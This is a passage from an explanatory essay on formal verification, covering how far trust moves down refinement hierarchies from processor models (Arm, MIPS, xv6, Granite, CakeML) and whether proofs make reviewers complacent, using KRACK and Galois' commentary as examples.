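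The errors that remain tend to be in rare cases. Armstrong and colleagues translated Arm's model into Sail, a language for describing instruction sets, and ran 15,400 of Arm's tests on the result. Only 24 tests, or about 0.15%, passed on the original but failed on the translation. Twelve of these failures involved square roots, eight involved exception handling and four involved marking memory pages as changed. The translated model also had trouble running recent versions of Linux, apparently because an expected page fault didn't occur, and they hadn't yet found out why. Starting a whole operating system can also leave parts of a model untested. When they started FreeBSD on their model of another instruction set, MIPS, it used only 84.8% of the lines of code generated from the model.

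An error in the model of a rarely used instruction matters only if the program uses that instruction. For example, a mistake about square roots does not affect a railway controller that never computes them. Such errors are more dangerous if attackers can choose what the processor runs, because they can look for the rare cases.

Some parts of a processor have had less testing than others. Reid's results left out almost half of Arm's suite, namely the tests for debugging and for several processors working together. For the xv6 proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to write their own model of how the cores share memory. In it, a core may see another core's writes late, but the writes take effect in a fixed order. The theorem doesn't cover a processor that lets them appear in a different order. So Premise 3 is more plausible for shared memory than for addition, even on the same chip.

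### When there is no well-tested lower level

In open settings, premise 3 is often true. A simple model of an epidemic might contain only the number of infected people and the rate at which they infect others. Forecasters can compare its predictions with reported cases every week. A more detailed model might include each person's daily contacts, but nobody can measure most of them. A proof that the detailed model refines the simple one would support the better-tested model with the worse-tested one.

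Using a lower-level model helps with a processor because engineers designed the processor to follow that model and can check each part separately. People didn't design epidemics, and modelers may not know which causes to include. Ammann says that in fields such as epidemiology, climate science and macroeconomics, people may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness because the causes are uncertain.

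The railway's axle counters are somewhere in between. Engineers can test a counter thoroughly and use the same type on many lines, but damage or a bad repair can make a well-tested assumption false at one site. Engineers therefore need to renew the evidence, which they mostly don't need to do for an instruction set.

### Trust that doesn't move

Even where premise 3 is true, refinement does not move all trust to the lowest level, because we must still trust the specification and the mapping at the top, as well as the proof tools. Five of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems were in specifications or tools.

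A recent proof about a processor shows what remains when nearly everything in the middle has gone. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, proved that a cryptographic program running on their processor doesn't reveal secrets through its timing, even to someone who watches every clock cycle. Their theorem removes every intermediate specification from the trusted computing base, including the instruction set. People still have to trust:

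- the top-level statement of what must stay secret,
- the functions that define what an attacker can observe,
- the models of memory and the outside world,
- the program that checks the proof, and
- the program that prints the circuit in Verilog.

The first two are at the top of the hierarchy, and mistakes there could make the theorem useless however low the proof goes.

The xv6 theorem has similar limits at the top level. If a user runs an unverified program in the kernel's sandbox, the theorem allows any output on the console until the machine is switched off, though it still guarantees that the program can't corrupt the kernel. "Verified" therefore doesn't cover console output in this case, and a more accurate processor model wouldn't change that.

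People can depend less on any one tool by using more than one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved the whole xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, so a mistake specific to one checker is less likely to have affected the result. Separate tools can still fail together, as when the false Collatz proof got past two Lean checkers.

### When another layer is worth adding

A team that extends a proof downwards replaces one assumption with several others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 1% doubt about the lowest-level model concerns the processor's instruction set. A proof about the circuit would remove this doubt, but the team would then have to trust a model of the circuit language, a program that turns the circuit into a chip layout, and a new model of the memory chip. The bound rises from 2.1% to 2.3% if all three have a 0.4% chance each of being wrong, but falls to 1.4% if the chance is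 0.1% each.

Gernot Heiser gave a problem of this kind as the reason for not using CompCert with seL4: the two proofs might interpret C differently. Adding a layer can also take too much work. Armstrong and colleagues would ideally have proved that their tools translate Sail correctly into the languages of several proof assistants. They decided that the effort would be prohibitive, especially while Sail was still changing, and tested the translation instead. They turned the proof-assistant version of one model back into a program, which passed the same test suite as the original. If Sail changes, they can rerun the tests, whereas they might have to rewrite a proof.

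Sometimes it is better to rely on a more trustworthy model at the same level. CakeML's proofs for Arm processors used to depend on an unofficial model that is easier to reason about than Arm's own. In *Taming an Authoritative Armv8 ISA Specification*, Kanabar, Fox and Myreen (2022) proved that the unofficial model simulates the official one, and then proved a CakeML compiler correct with respect to the official model. The new proof covers no more of the hardware, but it depends on a model that Arm maintains and tests.

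Armstrong and colleagues did something similar for the part of Arm's model that translates memory addresses. The main function alone has over 500 lines, so they wrote a simpler version and proved that both give the same result under stated conditions. For example, the processor must be running an ordinary program, with debugging and virtual machines turned off. The theorem covers only successful translations, so reasoning about what happens after a fault still requires the full model.

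These cases support stopping a hierarchy early when many people use and test its lowest model, and a refinement proof to a more detailed model would add about as much doubt as it removed. The team can then reasonably spend the effort on the specification or on more tests.

The exception is when the lower level describes a kind of failure that the higher one can't. An instruction set defines what multiplication returns, but not how long it takes. HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library, assumes that integer multiplication always takes the same time, which is false on some processors. Testing the results of multiplication would never reveal this.

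Lau and colleagues therefore model the processor one clock cycle at a time. They require an attacker's observations over m cycles to depend only on m and on public information:

observations(m, public, secret) = f(m, public)

The function f can differ between processors, but it must not use the secret. For example, a multiplier may finish early when one of its inputs is zero, as long as the processor's specification lists this as something an attacker can learn. Programmers then know to keep secrets out of multiplication. The proof doesn't cover power use or timing differences within a single clock cycle, so a device that an attacker can physically measure needs other protection.

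### Whether a proof makes reviewers relax

The sum above doesn't account for the possibility that people examine the specification and the lowest-level model less carefully when there is a proof. According to Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, the paper that announced the Wi-Fi attack raised the concern that proofs could make people complacent and discourage further audits.

With the invented numbers, reviewers would have to become very complacent to cancel the benefit. If they became twice as likely to miss an error in the specification, its share would rise from 1% to 2%, and the bound would rise from 2.1% to 3.1%. The specification's share would have to reach 5.9% for the bound to return to 7%. But in a project whose middle was already reliable, a much smaller increase in missed errors could outweigh the gain.

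Galois, a formal verification company, replies that a proof *should* discourage some work. It compares software to an adhesive sheet with air bubbles underneath. Several people take turns removing the bubbles without looking, and each can tell the next only what has been done so far. If the first person smooths one corner completely, the others can ignore it, but they learn very little if the first person pokes at random. In the same way, a clearly stated proof lets reviewers concentrate on what it leaves out.

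This is good advice, but it depends on reviewers knowing exactly what the proofs cover. Researchers had proved Wi-Fi's handshake and encryption secure separately, but nobody had proved them secure together, and the KRACK attack exploited that gap. The attack came twelve years after the handshake proof. It's hard to tell how much of the delay was due to complacency, because the standards were also behind a paywall, which Galois says discourages scientists from examining them.

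Galois partly blames people who write about proofs, saying they are tempted to announce that they have "proved this protocol secure" because they fear an exact theorem will sound dull. Kaashoek and Zeldovich instead insist that they proved one precise statement, not that xv6 is "correct or bug-free", and they give the statement's limits near the start of their paper.
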